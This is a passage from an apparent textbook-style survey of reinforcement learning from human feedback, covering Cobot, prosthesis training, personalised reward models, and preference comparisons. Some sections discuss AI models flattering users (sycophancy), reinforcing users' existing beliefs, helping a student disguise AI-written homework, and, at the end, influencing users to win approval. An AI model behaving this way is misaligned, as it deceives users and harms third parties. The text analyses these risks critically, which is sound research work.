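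All these guarantees protect R from the trainer, which is desirable only if R describes what she wants. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how experts write reward functions. A reward given only for success is often too sparse to learn from, so experts try richer versions and keep the one that gives the best results.

Booth and colleagues found that this process can overfit. A reward function that works well with one algorithm and its settings may work badly with another, because the expert has tuned it to the first algorithm as well as to the task. They showed this in computational experiments and found signs of it when they watched experts design rewards.

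The experts also typically made a more basic mistake by scoring each action on how good it was in each state, although the algorithm would maximise the sum of those scores over time. As a result, some of their reward functions specified the wrong task. Trainers in the maze and dog experiments made the same kind of judgement when they pressed keys. A hand-written reward may well have the same faults, particularly if its author never checked which complete behaviour earns the most reward.

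If the coded reward R is wrong, a method that preserves the optimal policies under R also preserves the error. Action biasing lets a trainer override R for a while, but as her influence fades, the learner returns to the behaviour she was trying to correct. A designer who trusts the trainer's judgement more than R should keep her influence from fading, and then needs an interpretation of her feedback that is sound without relying on R.

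## What users gain by training a system themselves

A learner should follow its trainer over a coded reward only if the trainer is the authority on what the task is. In most experiments so far, someone else had chosen the task, and the trainer only had to convey how to do it. Knox and Stone told their trainers to get the robot frog to the water, Thomaz and colleagues set the goal of baking a cake, and the number of cleared lines already defined success in Tetris.

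Users can also customise a system by using feedback to decide what its task is. If a user trains a robot vacuum cleaner to stay out of her study in the mornings, staying out becomes part of the task because she wants it.

Customisation changes what counts as an error. In the maze, praise for a step away from the water was a mistake, even if the trainer thought the step was a good one. When the user's own judgement defines success, her feedback is mistaken only if it misrepresents what she wants, for example because she hit the wrong key or the software attributed her key press to the wrong action. A filter that treats an unusual preference as a mistake and "corrects" it removes what the system needs to learn.

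Customising a system also changes how researchers evaluate it. They have to ask its user or test whether it predicts her later choices, and a good result for her is little evidence of how well the system would suit anyone else. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) applies this idea to reward models (functions trained to predict human feedback) by testing them against a user's own history and preferences.

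### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on each other. In September 1999, researchers connected Cobot, an agent that spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. At first it only responded to users, mainly by answering questions about who interacted with whom. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes what happened when they let the agent act unprompted and learn from users' rewards, from 10 May to 10 October 2000.

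Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions:

- **Silence:** do nothing.
- **Topics (four actions):** propose sports, propose politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or political section of the *Boston Globe*.
- **Roll calls (two actions):** start a local word game in which one user announces something, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot took either a noun or a verb phrase from recent conversation.
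- **Commentary:** describe the mood of the room, for example "It sure is quiet".
- **Introductions:** introduce two users it had not yet seen interact.

Anyone could give Cobot feedback by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. It credited all feedback to its most recent action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. Cobot was still answering questions, so some users probably meant to reward an answer when the software credited an unrelated action, such as a roll call.

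The researchers had Cobot learn a separate value function for each user instead of one for the whole community. They expected people to want different things, and they needed Cobot to learn quickly from fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month. They also expected a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback and did not want them to control Cobot's behaviour for everyone. For each user, Cobot recorded circumstances such as how active she was, how many of her friends were present and whether there had just been a roll call. It chose each action from a mixture of the policies it had learned for the people in the room.

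### What Cobot learned from 254 people

Cobot took 63,123 actions in the five months. Only 3,171 of them, about 5%, received feedback. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and 15 at least 50 times. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing all nine actions equally often, because they had either given too little feedback or had no consistent preference.

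The most active trainer, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for her with a probability of 0.99. User S gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred commentary, which Cobot learned to choose with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all actions were equally likely. In a longer account, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) show that Cobot's behaviour shifted towards each of these users' preferences when she was present, and that its choice of actions became more even again when she left.

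Some preferences depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and apparently wanted different behaviour there.

Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over the five months, which is normally a sign that a reinforcement learner is getting worse. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall partly to users' taste for novelty, since an action that amused them in May could irritate them later, and partly to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less feedback of either kind as Cobot learned to do what they liked, which COACH's designers would expect. But boredom with the training would produce the same decline, and the logs are not enough to tell which caused it.

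The actions Cobot learned to choose for User M matched her rewards almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the algorithm worked, but weaker evidence that she enjoyed the result, because Cobot learned from those same rewards. The study had no comparison group with an untrained Cobot. The study does show that one program can learn different behaviour for different people in a busy public space, at least for the few who train it persistently.

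### An artificial arm

A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb controlled by electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. In 2011, most amputees could not improve their limb's controller without going to a clinic. Even there, a wearer who wanted to zip up a new backpack might struggle to translate that goal into control settings. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) proposed that wearers could train the limb by rewarding and punishing it.

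They tested the idea on a simulated arm, using muscle signals recorded from an able-bodied person who repeatedly reached out, relaxed and pulled back. The program set the speed of the elbow and wrist every 5 milliseconds. A trainer watched a 3D model of the arm with the target position drawn over it, and pressed keys to give rewards of +0.5 or −0.5. After less than 10 minutes of the trainer's time, the arm followed the target angles for most of a test that used signals recorded on a different day.

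The trainer was still teaching a fixed task, because the experimenters had chosen the targets and the trainer could see them. But the trained arm settled consistently above or below some of the targets, which Pilarski and colleagues attribute largely to the trainer's judgment of what looked right. These offsets are errors if the aim is to match the target, but they would be part of what the trainer wanted if she were the wearer and found the arm comfortable to use.

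The controller adapts by trying more varied movements when the reward it expects stops arriving. This helps it follow a wearer whose intentions have changed. But if someone like User M stops pressing keys because she is satisfied, the controller receives a reward of 0 and may start to vary movements that were already good. Pilarski and colleagues warn that inconsistent feedback can damage a good policy. They mention turning learning off after training, but would prefer a method that keeps the reward signal steady when the user gives less feedback.

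The trainer also had an easier job than a real wearer, who would have to control the arm and judge it at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) extended the method to that case in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*.

### How much language-model users differ

Developers of language models usually train one reward model on many people's judgements and use it to train the system for everyone. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked at how much those people differ. They used a language model to summarise the preferences of individual ChatGPT users from their conversations in a dataset called WildChat. For a random sample of 5,000 users, the results were:

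| Aspect of the reply | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert-level, 59.8% | Easy for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Length | Full and informative, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious and formal, 84.5% | Casual and humorous, 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Clearly structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |

A system that followed the majority in every row would go against at least one preference for 36% to 74% of these users, depending on how much the minorities overlap. However, the preferences are inferred from what people asked ChatGPT to do, so someone who uses it to write business letters may appear to prefer a formal tone.

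### A reward model for each user

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example of how a shared reward model fails. User A prefers a formal reply to a casual one, and User B prefers the opposite. The shared model averages their judgements and gives both replies about the same score, which satisfies neither user.

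The obvious solution is a separate reward model for each user, but most people give too little feedback to train one from scratch, as Cobot's developers found. Many newer methods therefore learn a few scoring functions from everyone's feedback and give each user her own weights:

r(user, reply) = w₁V₁(reply) + w₂V₂(reply) + … + w_K V_K(reply)

Suppose V₁ measures formality and V₂ measures brevity. A long, formal reply scores +1 on V₁ and −1 on V₂, and a short, casual one scores −1 and +1. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the formal reply scores 0.8 overall and the casual one −0.8. For a user with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, these scores are reversed. With the average weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both replies score 0. Because everyone's feedback helps train V₁ and V₂, the system only has to learn a new user's two weights.

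Restrictions on the weights limit which users a model can represent. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes PAL, a method that represents each user as a weighted average of shared prototypes. An average can't represent a user whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) allows negative weights, so one user can dislike a quality that another likes.

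These methods usually need to know which person gave which feedback. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their method uses anonymous feedback to learn the main ways people's preferences differ, then adapts to a new user by asking a few questions. They report that this works in simulated control tasks for users unlike those in the original data.

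A developer can use a personal reward model to train a separate system for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a cheaper option, in which one shared system writes several replies and the personal reward model picks the best.

The amount of feedback each user has to give varies widely. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports win rates for a method called UserAlign after what appear to be different numbers of questions answered by each user. On one dataset, the win rate rose from 41% with no questions to 86% with about 34. On another, it rose from 52% to 85% with only 5.

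### Learning from the user's next message

Users of a chat system also give feedback without being asked. Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the messages in WildChat. It classified 26.5% as new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and only 1.25% as praise. Trainers with reward keys usually praise more than they blame, but people trying to get something done seem to comment mostly when a reply falls short.

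Jin and colleagues used these conversations in two ways. When a user asked for changes, a language model rewrote the original reply, and the system learned to prefer the new version. When a request had no follow-up, the system wrote 64 replies, and a reward model scored them using a summary of the user's preferences. The system then learned to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest.

To measure the benefit of personal rewards, the researchers trained another copy of the system on the same requests with shared rewards, which came from a reward model that ignored who was asking. OpenAI's o3 language model then compared the replies with ChatGPT's originals for 100 users. On how well replies suited the individual, the untrained system won 38.2% of comparisons, the one with shared rewards 52.7% and the one with personal rewards 61.0%. On overall quality, the figures were 32.5%, 47.9% and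 51.3%. Most of the improvement in overall quality therefore came from training with shared rewards, and personal rewards added 3.4 points.

Even this small gain depends on an AI judge that, like the training method, inferred each user's preferences from their past conversations. Ten people also preferred the personalised system's replies to the untrained system's in 74.0% of cases, but they were judging replies to other people's requests and did not compare the personalised system with the one that used shared rewards.

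Filtering the feedback made a much larger difference. When Jin and colleagues trained on the rewritten replies without filtering them, the improvement on user-based tests fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. They say the discarded material included harmful or inconsistent feedback and signals "misaligned with common expectations". Discarding this last category is a problem for customisation, because a user with unusual tastes may also go against common expectations. But part of the filter compares the rewrite with the user's own profile, which should protect some of these preferences.

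*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates a personal assistant while people use it. A second model reads each new message from the user and scores the assistant's previous reply as +1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model also turns it into a hint. The assistant then learns to respond as it would have with the hint. Thomaz and Breazeal similarly separated instruction from evaluation when they added a guidance channel to their kitchen robot.

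The test involved three users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions needed before the assistant's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row.

| Method | One model per user | One model shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
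| Scores and hints | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Scores only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0, which stores notes about the user | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee, a similar memory system | 15.1 | 14.9 |

When each user had her own model, training it was no faster than storing notes about her. Training had a clear advantage only when the three users shared a model. Those users asked for different kinds of work, so the experiment did not test what a shared model would do if two students wanted opposite styles for the same homework. All three users were language models following a script, with fixed preferences and a simple test for each, such as a minimum length, so real users may take longer to satisfy.

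### The case for customisation

The argument for letting people train their own systems has four premises:

1. Users want different things from the same system.
2. Each user is the best judge of what she wants.
3. She can convey it with the amount of feedback she is willing to give.
4. Giving it to her does no serious harm to her or to others.

The WildChat data support the claim that users differ, at least in style. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which researchers consider a single averaged preference inadequate when users disagree systematically. But someone who wants short replies can ask for them, and the results for memory systems suggest that a stored note may work about as well as training. Training has a stronger advantage when the user recognises what she wants but can't describe it, such as how an artificial arm should move.

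The user may well be the best judge of her own preferences, but they can change over time and with the situation. LambdaMOO users tired of jokes they had once rewarded, and Jin and colleagues found people who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick answers to everyday questions. A system can give recent feedback more weight and learn separate preferences for different situations. Both methods require more feedback, because each decision draws on less of what the system already has.

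That makes sparse feedback a more serious objection. Most people who trained Cobot gave too little feedback to have any visible effect. Sharing scoring functions between users, asking a few well-chosen questions and learning from ordinary messages reduce the work of giving feedback. There is still little evidence that these methods work with real people over months, because the tests mostly use simulated users or AI judges.

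The weakest claim about customisation is that it does no harm. A personal reward model learns what a user approves of, and she may approve of replies that agree with her. Suppose two people hold opposite views on a factual question and each rewards the answer that supports her own. In a shared reward model, their feedback partly cancels out, while two personal models each learn to favour the answer its user already believes. A related problem is sycophancy, in which a system trained on thumbs-up ratings learns to flatter its users.

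One possible limit is to let personal feedback control tone, length and format, and to judge factual accuracy by a common standard. This would preserve much of the benefit, since the preferences in the table above are all about style. But the boundary isn't always clear, because a user who rewards brevity may train the system to leave out caveats that would have changed her mind.

### Conflicts between users, and harm to other people

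When several people share a system, an action that one user rewards can annoy another. Cobot's mixture of policies limits how much one person can dominate. If Cobot averaged the policies equally, a group of User M and nine people with no preference would get a roll call about 30% of the time, compared with 22% without her.

But a mixture of favourites can miss a good compromise. Suppose one user values roll calls at 1 and commentary at 0, another has the opposite values, and both value introductions at 0.8. Alternating between their favourites gives each an average of 0.5, while introductions would give both 0.8. To find this compromise, the system has to add up their preferences, and that requires a common scale. User S gave about 1.5 units of feedback for each action she judged and User M about 1.0. These numbers don't show whether S cared more or just typed the command more often.

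*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a more formal process for shared decisions, in which personal reward models are potential members of a jury. The process applies what the paper calls democratic filtering and adapts the jury over time. People would have a say even when they are absent, but only to the extent that their reward models represent them accurately.

Cobot's developers also needed limits that did not depend on learning. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that they restricted how often it could act and let any user stop it from speaking aloud for a while. People could opt out of its statistics, and a group of regulars could tell it to ignore a particular player. Some users still complained that it filled the room with unwanted text, and most of the people who had to read its roll calls had probably never trained it.

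A system with only one user can still harm other people. The student in the OpenClaw-RL test wants to hide her use of AI from the people who mark her work, and Wang and colleagues count the assistant as successful when it learns to help her do this. It is a success as customisation, because the student got what she wanted, but the teaching assistant who grades the homework had no chance to give the model feedback on whether it should help with the deception.

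A developer can respond with rules that no user's feedback can change, such as a ban on helping with deception. Such rules protect people who have no reward key, but they also limit the user's authority over her own system, and someone else has to set that limit. In the Living Room, Cobot's owners and the regulars set it. For a commercial assistant, it would usually be set by the company that sells the assistant, which has its own reasons to keep the paying user happy.

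## From single ratings to reward models learned from comparisons

Cobot's users rewarded or punished one action at a time. The reward models behind chat systems learn mostly from **preference comparisons**, in which a person sees two behaviours or replies and says which is better. She no longer has to choose a number, but a reinforcement learner still needs numbers to maximise. A program has to work them out from her choices, which it can misread.

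The best-known method for learning a reward model from comparisons comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted non-experts to be able to teach complex behaviour that they could recognise but not demonstrate. Modern reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch and judge, so the researchers asked people about less than 1% of it and trained a reward model to score the rest.

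### Two clips and a question

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The learner acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the sum of the rewards that the reward model, r̂, predicts.
2. The program picks two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She says which she prefers, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The program discards the pairs she can't compare.
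3. Supervised learning adjusts r̂ to fit all her answers so far.

To fit r̂, the program predicts her choices with the **Bradley–Terry model**, which Bayesian learners also use for comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of r̂ over the steps in each clip. The probability that she prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. If the clips have sums of 3 and 1, the model gives clip 1 an 88% chance of being chosen. The error is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, so it is 0.13 if she picks clip 1 and 2.13 if she picks clip 2. The program adjusts r̂ to minimize the total error over all comparisons.

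The user never says which step made a clip better, but a step that appears often in the preferred clips will get a higher predicted reward. Because she judges recordings, the program doesn't have to account for her reaction time.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. In the example, this lowers the 88% to 84%. They trained several reward models, averaged their outputs, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing questions this way made the results worse in some tasks.

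### What the method shares with TAMER

Like TAMER, this method uses a learned model in place of the person. TAMER looks only one action ahead, but Christiano and colleagues treat r̂ as a true reward function and maximise its long-run sum, using algorithm settings that had worked well with coded rewards. They therefore return to the far-sighted learning that caused so much trouble in the maze.

Their learner also keeps training when nobody is watching. TAMER's trainers had to be present while it learned, which would be impossible for a game that takes thousands of hours to master.

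The researchers also found that they would need many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, but less useful per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this initial time no longer dominated the time spent judging.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

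| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually only slightly less effective than error-free simulated answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
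| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

For the robot tasks and Atari games, the researchers hid the coded reward from the learner and used it only to score the result. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched ones trained on the coded reward. Most of the judges were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and 30 minutes to 5 hours per task.

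In Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the game's own score, because people preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing another car. The score gave a similar learner too little feedback to learn from. But in Q*bert, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

These results show that the method can teach much more complex behaviour than earlier systems could. They are less conclusive about non-experts. The researchers themselves supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours, and each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

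Another test shows why the questions have to continue throughout training. When the program collected comparisons only at the start, r̂ captured only part of the task. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

### A constant that no comparison can reveal

Suppose a person compares clips of the robot in the corridor, and two moves make up each clip. She prefers moves towards G. Two different reward functions explain her choices equally well:

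| Clip | Total if right earns +1 and left earns 0 | Total if right earns 0 and left earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| B to C to G | 2 | 0 |
| B to C to B | 1 | −1 |
| B to A, then into the wall | 0 | −2 |

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two totals. The first clip's total is 1 higher than the second's in both columns, so both reward functions predict that she will choose it 73% of the time. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two functions.

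With rewards of +1 and 0, a far-sighted robot loops between B and C, as before, but with rewards of 0 and −1 it finishes. This is because, at γ = 0.99, turning back forever is worth about −50, while stepping into G is worth 0.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that this is a general problem. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the differences in total reward between clips of the same length, but it can change the best policy in an episodic task. They report that the problem was dramatic in their own experiments.

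Christiano and colleagues knew that their comparisons didn't determine the level of the rewards, so they shifted the predictions to average zero. In the corridor, the level would then depend on the robot's current behavior. If the robot went right in 90% of its moves, subtracting the average of 0.9 would leave +0.1 for right and −0.9 for left, and it would finish. If it went right in only 20% of them, the rewards would become +0.8 and −0.2. A round trip would then earn 0.6, so the robot would loop.

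Their learners avoided the level problem because the tasks never ended, so adding a constant to every reward could not change the best policy. The researchers hid the ends of Atari games from the learner and penalized a robot for falling instead of ending the episode. They gave a different reason for these choices, saying that an ending reveals information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the level problem may partly explain why other researchers also make every episode the same length.

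### Judging the outcome or the decision

The formula also assumes that people judge clips by the sum of the rewards within each one, which Knox and colleagues call its **partial return**. They propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. For each step, this shortfall is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where the star means that the learner acts optimally from then on. The **regret** of a clip is the sum of its shortfalls.

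In the corridor, the original coded reward is −1 per move and 0 for reaching G. In one clip the robot walks from A to C, and in another it walks from C to A. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. But every move in the first clip is optimal, so its regret is 0, while each move in the second has a shortfall of 2, so its regret is 4. With regret in place of partial return, and lower regret counting as better, the same Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% probability that people choose the first clip.

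The two models also treat luck differently. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it earns 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is right. If the prize falls to 9, the average is −0.5 and declining is right. In both cases, someone who judges only outcomes prefers winning to declining and declining to losing. If she does so without error, the learner can't infer from her choices whether to gamble. Someone who judges decisions prefers the right choice even when it turns out badly.

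When people compare clips by regret, a learner can also detect the constant. If right earns +1 and left earns 0 in the corridor, stepping into G is a serious mistake because it gives up an endless supply of reward. If a person keeps choosing clips that end in G, the choices are evidence against those rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that a learner can always recover the best policies from unlimited comparisons based on regret.

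### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model fits real people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van drives across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep costs 50, and each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks adjust that cost. The participants learned these rewards as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After the researchers excluded participants who showed poor understanding or inattention, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

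| Model | Average error | Roughly the same as giving each actual choice a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Neither model predicts people's choices very well, and the gap between the two is modest. But among pairs in which the clips' partial returns differed by a fixed amount, where the van started and ended still affected people's choices (p < 0.0001), which partial return can't explain.

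The regret model also learned from fewer comparisons. When trained on about 18 to 90, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the data only to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without it. This makes the regret result more convincing, but it still comes from one small game whose rewards all the participants had been taught.

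The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. The game was designed to make this difficult, but a person judging an unfamiliar task might do much worse. Regret compares an action with the best possible one, whereas the advantage in COACH compares it with what the learner currently does. Under the regret model, a person's preferences therefore wouldn't change as the learner improved.

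### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people judge behavior by regret, most systems have been fitting the wrong formula, yet many of them work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The regret of a step is the negative of its advantage under the best policy. When people choose by regret but a program assumes they choose by partial return, the program learns an estimate of that advantage and uses it as the reward function.

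The mistake does no harm if the estimate is perfect. The best action in every state then has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so no loop can earn more than 0. In the corridor, these advantages are the shaped rewards that even a myopic learner could follow.

A fitted estimate has errors, however, and comparisons still don't determine its overall level. If the best action in several states is estimated slightly above 0, a loop through those states has a positive total and the learner may never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the learner hurries to end the episode even when it should continue. Using the estimate as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-rated action in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small simulated grids. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach did better.

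One remedy is to include clips that continue after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. For example, a person might compare a clip of a robot that steps from C into G and stays there with a clip of one that steps back from C to B and then returns to C. If right earns +1 and left earns 0, both clips total 1 and she should have no preference. If right earns 0 and left earns −1, the totals are 0 and −1 and she should prefer the clip that finishes. Her preference therefore gives some information about the level of the rewards. In the experiments, these clips moved the ratings of the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way.

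Knox and colleagues prefer the simpler solution of taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change that choice. This is TAMER's rule with comparisons in place of key presses, and it has the same drawback: the learner would have no reason to find a way round a blocked route. A program can instead use the regret formula to learn a proper reward function, but it must then keep re-estimating the best achievable values as that function changes, which is hard in large tasks.

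### Changing how people are asked

A designer can also try to make people's answers fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this with versions of the delivery game.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
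| Teach people to work it out | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be sure |

Displaying the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so it only proves that people can be influenced. Teaching is more practical, but regret takes a lot of work to calculate, and the researchers suspect that people who learned it were too tired to apply it in a new game. Even so, untrained people's answers in that game fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return.

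Rewording the question takes almost no effort. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, where they already tended to be. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people think about expected outcomes moved their answers towards regret instead.

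Most of the changes, including the rewording, also led to better learned reward functions. One exception was teaching partial return, which made people's answers fit the formula more closely but led to worse driving. The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only nine or ten people. Still, a few words on the screen can change how people answer a comparison, so it is risky to treat their answers as a direct reading of what they want.

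The researchers cite evidence from other studies that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Like the dog trainers, these people seem to be communicating with a learner.

### Ratings against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people's comparisons were more consistent. But when they measured how well each method worked, they used simulated answers instead of human ones. Comparisons worked much better for robot control, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither method was consistently better in Atari games.

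In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested 20 non-experts, who each taught one of three simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. On average they gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. The robots trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons, or better. People found rating less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

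People rating clips gave more labels per minute partly because each comparison involves two clips. People comparing pairs watched about 17 clips a minute, slightly more than raters did. But a good-or-bad rating and a choice between two clips can each carry at most one bit of information, so raters could still supply more information in the same time. Because the study had only six or seven people per robot, it is stronger evidence that ratings are practical than that they are better than comparisons.

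With ratings, a person can also say that both clips are bad, which comparisons don't allow. In this method, however, the ratings don't determine the overall level of the rewards, because the program rescales the predicted totals so that the worst rated clip scores 0 and the best scores 1, which removes any constant added to every step. The program then sets the boundary between "bad" and "good" so that the proportion of clips on each side matches the proportion in the person's ratings. This is a sensible way to handle people who praise generously, but it discards the information that might have shown whether a clip was worth repeating.

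*Pref-GUIDE* asks trainers only for ratings and turns them into comparisons by pairing ratings given close together. If a trainer becomes stricter and all her ratings drop by 0.4, the order within each short period stays the same. This insensitivity to an added constant sends the corridor robot into a loop, but here it removes the drift in her standards. Ji and Chen report that the version that pools many people's judgements did better than reward functions written by experts. A designer can therefore collect ratings, which are easy to give, and still interpret them as comparisons.

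### One score for a whole answer

Developers of language models adopted the same formula, but each "clip" is now a single action, a complete answer. A person picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a single score. Knox and colleagues list InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 among the systems trained this way.

During training, the language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It receives a reward of 0 for every token except the last, when the reward model scores the whole answer. The model has to plan within the answer but not beyond it, because the user's next message doesn't affect the score. The discount factor between answers is therefore effectively 0, which makes the method closer to TAMER than to the 2017 work, where robots learned to maximize long-term reward.

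The undetectable constant is harmless here because every prompt gets one answer and one score, so adding 10 to all the scores doesn't change which answer is best. The constant would matter if a developer added up the scores over a conversation. Suppose every good answer scores 1. An assistant that solves a problem in one turn gets a total of 1, and one that spreads the same help over five turns gets 5. If the developer subtracts 2 from every score, the comparisons between single answers stay the same, but the totals become −1 and −5, so the shorter conversation now scores higher.

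Knox and colleagues point out that developers of conversational systems had not explained why they ignored later turns. The comparisons don't justify this choice, because when each clip contains only one action, the fitted scores are the same for any discount factor γ. If people judge regret, however, the scores estimate an advantage, and the existing software is correct to choose the highest-scoring action without looking ahead.

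### Human comparisons in 2026

Comparisons are now so common that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from human preferences, as Metz and colleagues note. But in 2026 developers of language models also use rewards from automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. They also use AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers in place of a person.

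An automatic check is a coded reward function. It costs little to run and is consistent, but it rewards only what it measures, so a program that passes its tests may still be unreadable. Human judgement matters most where nobody can write such a check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. Developers rarely publish how much of each kind of reward they use, so it is hard to say how much less important human comparisons have become.

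AI feedback can extend a small amount of human judgement to many more answers. Jin and colleagues used it this way, as did OpenClaw-RL. But the feedback still has to be interpreted. If a developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit scores to an AI judge's comparisons, the level of the scores is as arbitrary as it is with human comparisons. The developer also has to decide whether the judge should assess the outcome or the decision, and the wording of the judge's instructions may matter as much as the wording of a question put to a person.

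Most language-model training from preferences still treats each answer separately. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that, as far as they know, comparisons of whole multi-turn interactions are not yet widely used in training. They expect the choice between partial return and regret to matter more as language models learn longer tasks. An assistant that works for an hour can reach a good result through careless steps or a bad result through sensible ones, so a person comparing two such attempts may be judging the results or the steps.

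## Training on user approval when the learner can influence the user

When an assistant works on a task for an hour, it usually also writes the summary that the user reads before rating the work, so the learner supplies part of the evidence for its own score. The corridor robot's trainer, by contrast, saw every move, and nothing the robot did could change her mind about where the goal was.

### The argument from influence

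The argument that training on approval can reward influence has four premises:

1. Training makes the learner more likely to do whatever wins approval.
2. A user's approval depends on her beliefs and mood as well as on the quality of the behaviour.
3. The learner can affect those beliefs and that mood.
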